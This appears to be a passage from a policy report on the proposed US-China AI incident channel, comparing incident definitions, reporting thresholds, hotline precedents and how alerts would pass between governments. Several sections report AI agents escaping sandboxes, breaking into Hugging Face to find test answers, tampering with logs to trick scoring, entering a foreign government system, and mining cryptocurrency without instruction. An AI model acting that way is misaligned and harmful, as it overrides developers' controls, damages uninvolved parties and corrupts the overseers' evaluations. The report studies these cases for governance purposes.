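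The Foreign Ministry had also rejected spying accusations involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, calling them "groundless" and "a smear", *The Straits Times* reported. *The New York Times* had reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. The affair put espionage back in the news while the two governments were discussing how much to tell each other about their AI systems, though it had no direct connection with the incident channel.

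The ministry's handling of the cargo ship story in September reveals more about the channel. Asked about CNN's report, a spokesperson said only that they were not aware of the situation, according to 虎嗅网. China would have been the injured party, and the ministry could have used the case to argue for the kind of line the two governments were about to announce. It may have kept quiet to avoid a quarrel around Xi's visit, but its reply still suggests that Beijing does not readily discuss individual incidents in public, even when the mistake was American.

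Beijing's reserve in November is therefore hard to interpret. It may not have accepted Bessent's additions, or it may have left any announcement to Xi. Beijing also gave no answer at first to the American proposal in September, as Stanciuc reported, but it agreed to a channel within the week.

### The position on the eve of the summit

The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that observers expected no big changes from Shenzhen. On 16 November, the US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad. Specialists outside government had also been working on the subject, including at a Brookings Institution discussion on how to run the dialogue, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

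As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue's next exchange, though it was due that month. They may have intended the leaders' meeting to serve as that exchange, or planned for officials to meet alongside it.

The table sets out what was known about each part of the framework on 18 November, the day before Trump and Xi met.

| Part of the framework | Confirmed on the record | Only reported, from unnamed sources | Unknown on 18 November |
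|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both governments agreed to it in September and announced a further exchange. Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. | Officials held technical talks in October. | The date of the next exchange, and how often the dialogue would meet after that |
| AI incident response | Both governments agreed in September to establish an incident channel. Only Bessent said publicly that it would carry alerts about serious incidents. | Officials were negotiating incident response as part of a package. | Who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, and what each government should do after an alert |
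| Information exchange | Both governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits. Only Bessent publicly expected an exchange of testing practices. | Information exchange was a separate part of the package. Washington had earlier floated having laboratories share information to prevent cyberattacks. | Whether Beijing accepted Bessent's agenda, what information would pass, and whether companies would take part |
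| Announcement of the whole package in Shenzhen | Neither government had promised one. | Cooperation on AI was a "potential deliverable". | Whether the leaders would announce anything beyond the September texts |

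## What counts as an AI incident

The US and Chinese governments have published no definition of an AI incident, although someone must decide that an event is one before either government can use the incident channel. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes's summary, that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. Without such criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

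Negotiators had many definitions to borrow from, but most of them cover what companies should report to their own regulators rather than what a government should tell a rival.

### Five kinds of event

People use the term for at least five kinds of event:

- An accident, in which an AI system gives a wrong result or breaks down and harm follows, although nobody intended it. The chatbot report that nearly sent American special forces aboard a Chinese cargo ship almost caused one.
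- Criminal misuse, in which people outside government use a system for hacking, fraud or worse, and it works as they want it to.
- Loss of control, as when a model escapes from its test environment and attacks an outside company.
- A deliberate state operation, in which a government uses AI against another country, as Anthropic accused Beijing of doing with its Claude models in 2025.
- A dangerous capability or flaw found before any harm, as when a developer learns what its model could do, or a researcher using AI finds a hole in widely used software.

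Governments' reasons for reporting an incident or keeping quiet about it depend on the kind of incident. Criminal misuse, which Bessent started with in May, is the easiest to discuss. Accidents and losses of control are harder to admit, but they are also the events the other side could most easily misread. Announcing a dangerous capability may reveal how far ahead a country is.

No government will use the channel to report its own espionage, but one could use it to deny an operation. For example, it could say that an intrusion came from a company's runaway test and not from an intelligence agency, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

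### The OECD and the European Union

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China, published the most widely used definition in May 2024, in OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. As the research site beSpacific quotes it, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

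- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition has no minimum severity, so a copyright infringement and a power cut can both qualify. But the harm must have happened. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", and the cargo ship case would be one, because nobody boarded the ship. By contrast, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

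The EU AI Act's definition requires more serious harm. According to the text quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have no agreed way to measure when harm to health becomes serious.

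The act also obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. It also sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the act's definition does not name, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Companies that sign the code must report as soon as they have reasonable grounds to suspect that their model was involved.

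The code also defines near misses, but companies do not have to report them separately. They have to mention patterns of near misses only when they report an incident that did happen.

According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident. The United States and China would probably need a similar understanding. Otherwise each would worry that the other could treat its alert as an admission of fault and demand compensation.

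### California's "critical safety incident"

The United States has no federal equivalent, so the closest American definition is in a California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- Someone gains access without permission to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
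- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.
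- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt or property is destroyed. If foreign spies stole the weights of the best American model and nobody was injured, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to California. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with an identical definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

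SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. State officials may pass a report to the federal government but do not have to, and they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. A company could therefore comply fully with the law without Bessent's Treasury learning of an incident.

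### China's rules

China's strictest reporting duties cover cybersecurity incidents, whether or not they involve AI. The duties start at a level translated as "relatively major" or "relatively significant", and Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* notes that companies need not report anything below it. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it disrupts water, power, transport, medical care or other daily services for more than 100,000 people or more than 30 percent of a city's population. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a leak or theft of important data also counts if it seriously threatens national security and social stability.

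The Chinese deadlines, which Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) sets out, are far shorter than the Western ones:

| Rule | Event | First report due | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Relatively major incident at an operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The responsible department and the police |
| China | Relatively major incident at another network operator | 4 hours | The provincial internet regulator |
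| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
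| EU code | Death | 10 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The EU's AI Office |

Chinese officials could learn of a serious incident on the day it happened, while American officials might wait two weeks to hear of a similar one. But China's reporting rules apply to whoever runs the affected network, while California's apply to whoever developed the model. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a foreign network without disrupting anything in China, the company might not have to report it under the Chinese rules.

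In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards body, TC260, also published an emergency-response guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and "content security breaches", and ranks their severity, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). In Chinese regulation, content security includes politically forbidden material. The US government has no use for alerts about chatbots breaking Chinese censorship rules, so the two governments could not simply adopt the whole list.

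TC260 had released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 a week earlier. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the framework's five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", which depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The levels rate the risk of an AI application, and a system might stay at the highest level for years without anything going wrong. They could not serve directly as a notification threshold because they do not measure how bad an event was.

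The framework is still useful evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said on the internet regulator's website that the framework's main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

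The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in the month of the Shenzhen summit, offers the wording closest to common ground. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or failure of an AI system" directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. This is nearly the same as the OECD's definition. Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The text does not represent any government's position, but it is strong evidence that the two countries' experts can agree on what the words mean. It also gives Beijing a version from outside the OECD, to which China does not belong.

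The World Internet Conference leaves military AI out of its work, and the EU AI Act exempts it. Yet the cargo ship case, probably the year's most dangerous misunderstanding between the United States and China, began with an analyst working for the American armed forces.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in was a loss of control, and outsiders have investigated it unusually closely. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

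OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents got out through an internal service with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board, and that some tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the scoring system.

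The attack imposed costs on a company that had nothing to do with the test, so it fits the OECD's definition if those costs count as harm to property. The European code is a closer match because it names cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. China's rules would have placed the duty to report mainly on the victim, and only if the damage had been large enough.

Lawyers disagree about whether the OpenAI case counts as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three kinds of critical safety incident because nobody was hurt and losses were limited, and they doubt that the fourth applies. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill.

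The findings from August also strengthen the case that SB 53 applied. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Investigators have since reported the agents' attempts to alter logs. The law also lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. It is still unclear whether a break-in that injured nobody "demonstrates" a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had informed law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local.

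Both companies are American, and nobody has reported damage in China. Beijing would still have had good reason to want a warning while the agents were loose, because the agents picked their target by guessing where the answers were and could have guessed a server in China. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Chinese officials would probably reach the same conclusion if they found such an intruder in a Chinese network and traced it to an American company.

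However, a warning might have come too late. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. During those days, the American government could have told Beijing that an attack had happened, but not whose agents were responsible.

In another case, in June, OpenAI said one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reported. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Under the OECD's definition, this might be only a hazard. But an American company's AI had entered a foreign government's systems without permission, and Beijing would surely want to hear of such a case if the systems were Chinese.

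### Criminal attacks and the PHP flaws

The large number of cyberattacks in the autumn raises a different problem. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found that the methods were not new but had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

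Each successful attack that damages property or violates people's rights is an AI incident under the OECD's definition. Few would be serious enough to count under the European or Chinese rules. SB 53 would cover almost none of them, because its four kinds of incident do not include ordinary crimes committed with a working model.

Neither government would want an alert about each attack. The receiving government could do little in response, even if the attackers had used an open-weight model from its own country, because developers cannot recall such a model. But either government would benefit from hearing that the other had also seen a sharp overall rise in attacks, which would suggest that attackers' capabilities had changed. In Japan, for example, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200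 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

Gomez and colleagues propose an alert rule that would respond to an abnormal change in the rate of harm. Some harms occur constantly in every country, so a rule that responded to any cross-border harm would always be triggered and give officials no useful information. Banks handle fraud, which also never stops, in a similar way, by acting when losses exceed a level they have set in advance. The two governments would first have to count attacks in the same categories, which they do not do.

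Researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, before any known harm had occurred. They had help from OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes in October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they could be fixed.

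This was probably not an AI incident. The models did what the researchers asked, and their work made the software safer. It was at most a hazard under the OECD's definition, and it meets none of the other definitions. Both governments had a strong interest in the flaws, since websites in both countries run on PHP. But an alert before the fix would have given a rival's intelligence services a way into a large part of the internet, and once the fix was out, the alert would only have repeated public news.

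### Capabilities found in testing, and a Chinese case

The hacking ability that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview was also a hazard in the OECD's terms, but the other definitions do not cover it. During testing, a researcher challenged an early version of the model to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went beyond the task and found a way to the wider internet, according to KQED. SB 53 would probably exclude the escape because the researcher had asked for it, but finding a way to the wider internet is harder to classify.

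In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a safety threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work until security improved (Fortune, 2026). Beijing had an obvious interest in both discoveries, but it learned about them from the companies' public announcements. An official alert would have been useful only if it had come earlier or included details the companies had withheld, and American officials would be reluctant to provide either.

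Chinese developers have said much less. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model, though it noted that the others' silence did not mean nothing had happened. At least one Chinese team has described a smaller incident. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper published at the end of 2025 by a team connected with Alibaba, reports that the company's firewall raised alarms about its own servers while the team was training an agent called ROME. The team at first suspected an ordinary security breach, then found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either.

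The team reported no harm to outsiders, so this was a near miss or a minor loss of control, and it would have fallen below the reporting threshold in all three jurisdictions. US officials did not need an urgent call about it, but they had reason to want the information because the agent had reached outside its intended environment during training, much as OpenAI's agents did some months later. A scheduled exchange between technical officials would suit such a case better than an alert.

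### Setting the notification threshold

If the two governments set the threshold too low, the officials who answer the line will receive alerts they cannot use and may start ignoring them. Every alert also gives the other side information. A report that a model escaped, for example, shows what the model can do and where its developer's security failed. American intelligence officers have been trying out Mythos, and Chinese officials have no reason to assume that the Americans would use a report of a weakness only to fix it.

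A low threshold could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting duties depend on what a risk assessment finds, companies have a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments. A developer that expected its findings to reach a foreign rival would have an even stronger reason.

If the threshold is too high, no one will report an incident until the damage is done. SB 53, for example, uses figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and nobody needs a special channel to learn about a disaster of that size. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer often sees the dangerous event, such as the theft of a model, but not the harm, which happens later and somewhere else. If the harm happens in the other country, a government that waits for proof will be telling its counterpart something it already knows, and will have to explain why it did not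 call sooner.

Public health offers a way around this. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI with a short list of events that call for an immediate alert whether or not anyone has been harmed: a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. When they tested their full set of criteria on ten cases, five called for escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Even carefully designed criteria can therefore exclude cases that officials might want to know about.

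The list of incidents to report would have to be shorter for Washington and Beijing. Neither will tell the other that someone has stolen its best model, especially if it suspects the other of the theft. Loss of control is the best candidate, provided the AI system has got into computers other than its developer's. Neither government wants such an event, the victim could easily mistake it for an attack, and a first alert can be brief. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at the start and a fuller report once the danger has passed, which would also limit how much a government has to reveal before the weakness is fixed.

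Under such a rule, the government that has to make the call would still have to judge for itself what counts as control. The rule also depends on what companies tell their own governments. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told American officials, although the relevant law arguably did not require it to.

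## How an alert would pass between the two governments

Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a hospital's server in Shanghai. OpenAI would first have had to notice the attack and report it to American officials. Someone in Washington would then have had to decide to tell Beijing and get the message to a Chinese official who could recognise it as genuine and act on it.

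Neither the September lists nor Bessent's 10 November speech, as The Straits Times reported it, named an office to handle such a message. The table shows which bodies would probably act, based on their existing duties.

| Step | Likely American body | Likely Chinese body | Designated by mid-November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer or the victim | The developer, the victim or CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | None for the channel |
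| Report to a national authority | CAISI, or the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) | The internet regulator (CAC) and the police | Only under domestic rules: state offices in the US, with no federal equivalent, and the regulator and police in China |
| Decision to notify | The National Security Council with the Treasury, and in grave cases the president | The party leadership, advised by CAC and the security ministries | None |
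| Transmission and authentication | The Treasury or the State Department | He Lifeng's trade team or the Foreign Ministry | None |
| Acknowledgement | Duty officers at whichever office runs the line | The same | None |
| Reply and follow-up | CAISI and CISA, with the developer | CAC and CNCERT, with the developer | None |

### From the company to its government

Developers are not always the first to notice an incident. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that TC260's 2025 emergency guidance recommends automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This suits a chatbot that customers are already using, but it could easily miss an agent that breaks out during training.

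China has added AI incidents to the system it uses for other disasters. The guidance follows the four phases of the national emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 the government's emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. None of the phases, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, includes warning another country.

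New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the reports still go to a state rather than the federal government. In Washington, CAISI would be the natural place for a developer to call, because it already has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, as the Asia Society analysts note. But those agreements cover only testing, and if a company's agents had just entered a Chinese hospital's computer systems, its lawyers might well tell it to say as little as possible.

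*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring AI developers to report incidents to the national government. A developer that discovered an incident would quickly send an agency a short form describing what led to it, its effects and what the company had done to limit them. The agency would then coordinate containment where necessary. The proposal is modelled on the rules for nuclear power, under which American operators must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and keep reporting as the event unfolds. A first alert to Beijing would need much the same information, so officials could write it by shortening the company's form.

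### Deciding whether to call

Bessent leads the dialogue, but a message about a weakness in an American model would concern several other agencies. The National Security Agency both attacks and defends computer systems, and the Asia Society analysts expect it to insist on a major role in assessing frontier models. Its officers might want to study the weakness before China hears of it. The National Security Council normally settles such disputes, but that could take days, and no published procedure allows anyone to send a first notice in the meantime.

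Chinese leaders might hear of an incident quickly but still respond slowly. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China, so the Asia Society analysts think the regulator's assessments of AI threats are likely to reach the top leadership fast. But Freeman and McFarland write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the leadership has consulted the relevant bodies and decided on a response. Lower-level officials who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence.

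The two governments could shorten this step by agreeing in advance on a few kinds of event that a duty officer may report without asking for approval. Leaders would then have made the difficult decision about what to report once, before any particular company or weakness was involved.

### Sending the message and getting an answer

The best clue to who would answer on the Chinese side is a Commerce Ministry statement, which points to He Lifeng's trade team. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the New York meeting had included the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", and that China would keep in close touch on follow-up work through the same mechanism. However, the spokesperson was talking about the whole round of talks, a day before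 the White House announced the channel.

Trade negotiators are used to scheduled meetings and calls, but an emergency line needs people on duty at all hours who can understand a technical message. The two governments' existing emergency lines would not help much either. A call on the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. That is too long for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents needed only hours.

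The receiving office also has to know that the message is real. An attacker inside a ministry's email system could send a false notice of an accident, and AI can now imitate an official's voice on the telephone. Governments usually guard against this by installing dedicated terminals and exchanging encryption keys and lists of the officers allowed to send messages. Technicians from both sides have to meet to arrange this before the first emergency, and neither government has announced such a meeting.

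Freeman and McFarland pass on a suggestion from Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, that a text-based line could let the receiving officer confirm that a message had arrived without formally replying to it. This would suit a system in which junior officials are not allowed to speak for the government. The sender would learn only that a person had received the message, but American officials have sometimes waited days to learn even that.

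A useful reply would be more technical. Beijing would want to know which computers the agents were using, whether they were still active and how to shut them out. Washington would need to know what the hospital's staff could see. Engineers at the company and the hospital would have most of this information. If every question has to pass through both governments, the agents may have moved on before the answer arrives, so the agencies that handle the reply would need permission to bring company staff onto the line.

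### What Washington and Moscow learned

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy relied on a telegraph company's messenger, and the ambassador later recalled hoping that he would not stop on the way (Ruhl 2024). The crisis showed that ordinary diplomacy was too slow, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline. Ruhl takes that hotline as a model for AI in his Lawfare article, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

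The first hotline carried text, not speech, to "allow time to carefully read and then respond", a phrase Freeman and McFarland quote. Operators tested it every hour. The two governments used it dozens of times, beginning with the Six-Day War of June 1967. During that war Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had received the message and passed it to Egypt. Johnson was explaining an action that Soviet commanders could see and might have misread, and an alert about a runaway AI agent would have the same main purpose.

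The hotline did not oblige either side to call. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, often called the accidents agreement, that made some calls mandatory. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The threshold depended on how dangerous a misunderstanding could be, so the duty applied even if no one had been hurt. The agreement is the closest precedent for a duty to report AI incidents, although no accidental launch is publicly known to have tested it.

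The United States and the Soviet Union faced something close to a test of this kind of alert in October 1986, when an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Ronald Reagan the next day that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. By contrast, the Soviet government made no prompt public statement when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, before it had announced the accident.

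Chernobyl led to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated within five months. A country must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and, as far as it knows them, the cause and the likely spread. Every member must also name a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The United States and China are both members, so each has already accepted a duty to warn other countries about accidents involving a dangerous technology.

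Under the convention, each government judges for itself whether it has had such an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that had most likely come from the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its plants was responsible, and no country reported a release. Other countries could still measure the ruthenium and estimate where the wind had carried it from. The victim of a computer intrusion often sees only the last machine the attack passed through, so a government would find it easier to stay silent about an AI incident.

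The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, took over routine messages. Their staff exchange notices about missile launches and, while the arms-control treaties were in force, also exchanged notices about weapons and inspections. The American centre is in the State Department. According to Karson and Koh, a diplomat directs it and the deputy is a serving senior officer, traditionally from the Air Force. Because the staff handle ordinary messages all the time, they already know the equipment and the format when an urgent one has to be sent.

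In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents too. Three years later the Obama administration used that channel to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but Moscow did not accept the accusation. Routine notices have been more durable. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep announcing missile launches because a separate agreement covered them. A US–China AI channel might likewise survive a trade dispute if it had its own short agreement and its own staff.

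### How Beijing has used its lines to Washington

The two governments agreed in April 1998 to set up a secure telephone link between their presidents so that they could speak quickly and candidly. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident, and President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Bill Clinton's call.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Karson and Koh say that calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered. Both governments needed to know at once whether the collision was deliberate, and the United States also had its crew on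 the ground in China.

The defence telephone link, which followed in 2008 after years of negotiation, was meant for contact between the two militaries' leaders. The two sides added video in 2015. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese commanders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to reassure his counterpart that this would not happen.

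The link failed in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Beijing had said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined the call. The Chinese ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had thought the link was meant for cases like this.

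The cyber hotline had a narrower purpose. If one country's investigators asked the other for help with an attack and did not get it, officials could use the line to raise the matter at a higher level. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi agreed to the hotline in September 2015 as part of a new dialogue on cybercrime, and Freeman and McFarland date its start to 2016. It is the closest of these links to an AI incident channel because it deals with intrusions and involves civilian agencies. It is not known to have calmed any well-known dispute, and the cybercrime dialogue itself lapsed during Trump's first term.

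These cases have led many Americans to conclude that Beijing does not answer in a crisis, which would be a reason not to rely on any new line. Freeman and McFarland see a more specific pattern. China took the call in 2020 because it thought an American attack might be imminent and wanted to know what Washington intended. In 2023 it was the accused party and had little to gain from talking. China can also give notice, as it did in September 2024 before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific.

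If that pattern holds, the incident channel would work better for admitting mistakes than for asking questions. Beijing would have good reason to take a call about American agents loose in a Shanghai hospital, but much less reason to take one asking why a Chinese agent was inside an American bank. But Clinton was also trying to explain an American mistake in 1999, and Jiang would not hear him. Many people in China never believed that the bombing was an accident.

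### Why a notice can calm a crisis

A government that attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident, so a notice that an attack was accidental can reassure the victim only if innocent governments send one more often than guilty ones do.

Suppose Chinese investigators find an American AI agent in the hospital's network. They think it 60 percent likely that the US government directed the intrusion and 40 percent likely that it was an accident. They also believe that Washington would send notice in 50 percent of accidents but in only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, since an attacker usually prefers to stay hidden. In 100 such cases they would expect the following:

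| | Notice arrives | No notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Accident | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Share that are deliberate | 23% | 73% | 60% |

If notice arrives, the investigators are in one of the 26 cases in the first column. Six of those are attacks, so their suspicion of an attack falls from 60 to 23 percent. If no notice arrives, they are in one of the other 74 cases. Of those, 54 are attacks, so their suspicion rises to 73 percent. Once a channel exists, silence is therefore evidence of an attack, whereas before, investigators could infer little from it because governments usually did not call.

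The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability based on new evidence. The odds of an attack start at 60 to 40, or 3 to 2. A notice is five times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so receiving one divides those odds by five, which brings them to 3 to 10, a probability of 23 percent. If attackers sent notice as often as the innocent, in half of all cases, a notice would not change the odds, and the investigators would still put the chance of an attack at 60 percent.

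An attacker could easily phone in a notice too. But a notice that lists the computers involved and explains how to block them would end the attacker's own operation, and the victim's engineers could check it against their records the same day. Such details make a notice believable, but they are also the information governments will least want to share.

Slow detection weakens the signal. If developers traced their runaway agents in time to report only 25 percent of accidents, a notice would lower the suspicion to 38 percent and silence would raise it to 64 percent. Investigators could conclude less from silence in the first days, when the American company might not yet know that the agent was its own. A stricter duty to report would strengthen the signal. If notice followed 90 percent of accidents, silence would raise the suspicion to 93 percent, so a government that had promised to report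 would look guilty whenever one of its companies missed an accident.

The effect of a notice also depends on how strongly the recipient already suspects an attack. Someone 95 percent sure of an attack would still be 79 percent sure after the same notice. This may be roughly what happened in 1999, when Chinese leaders found it hard to believe the American military could hit an embassy by mistake. An alert is most useful to investigators who have not yet made up their minds, which is another reason to send it early.

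### Proposals for the channel

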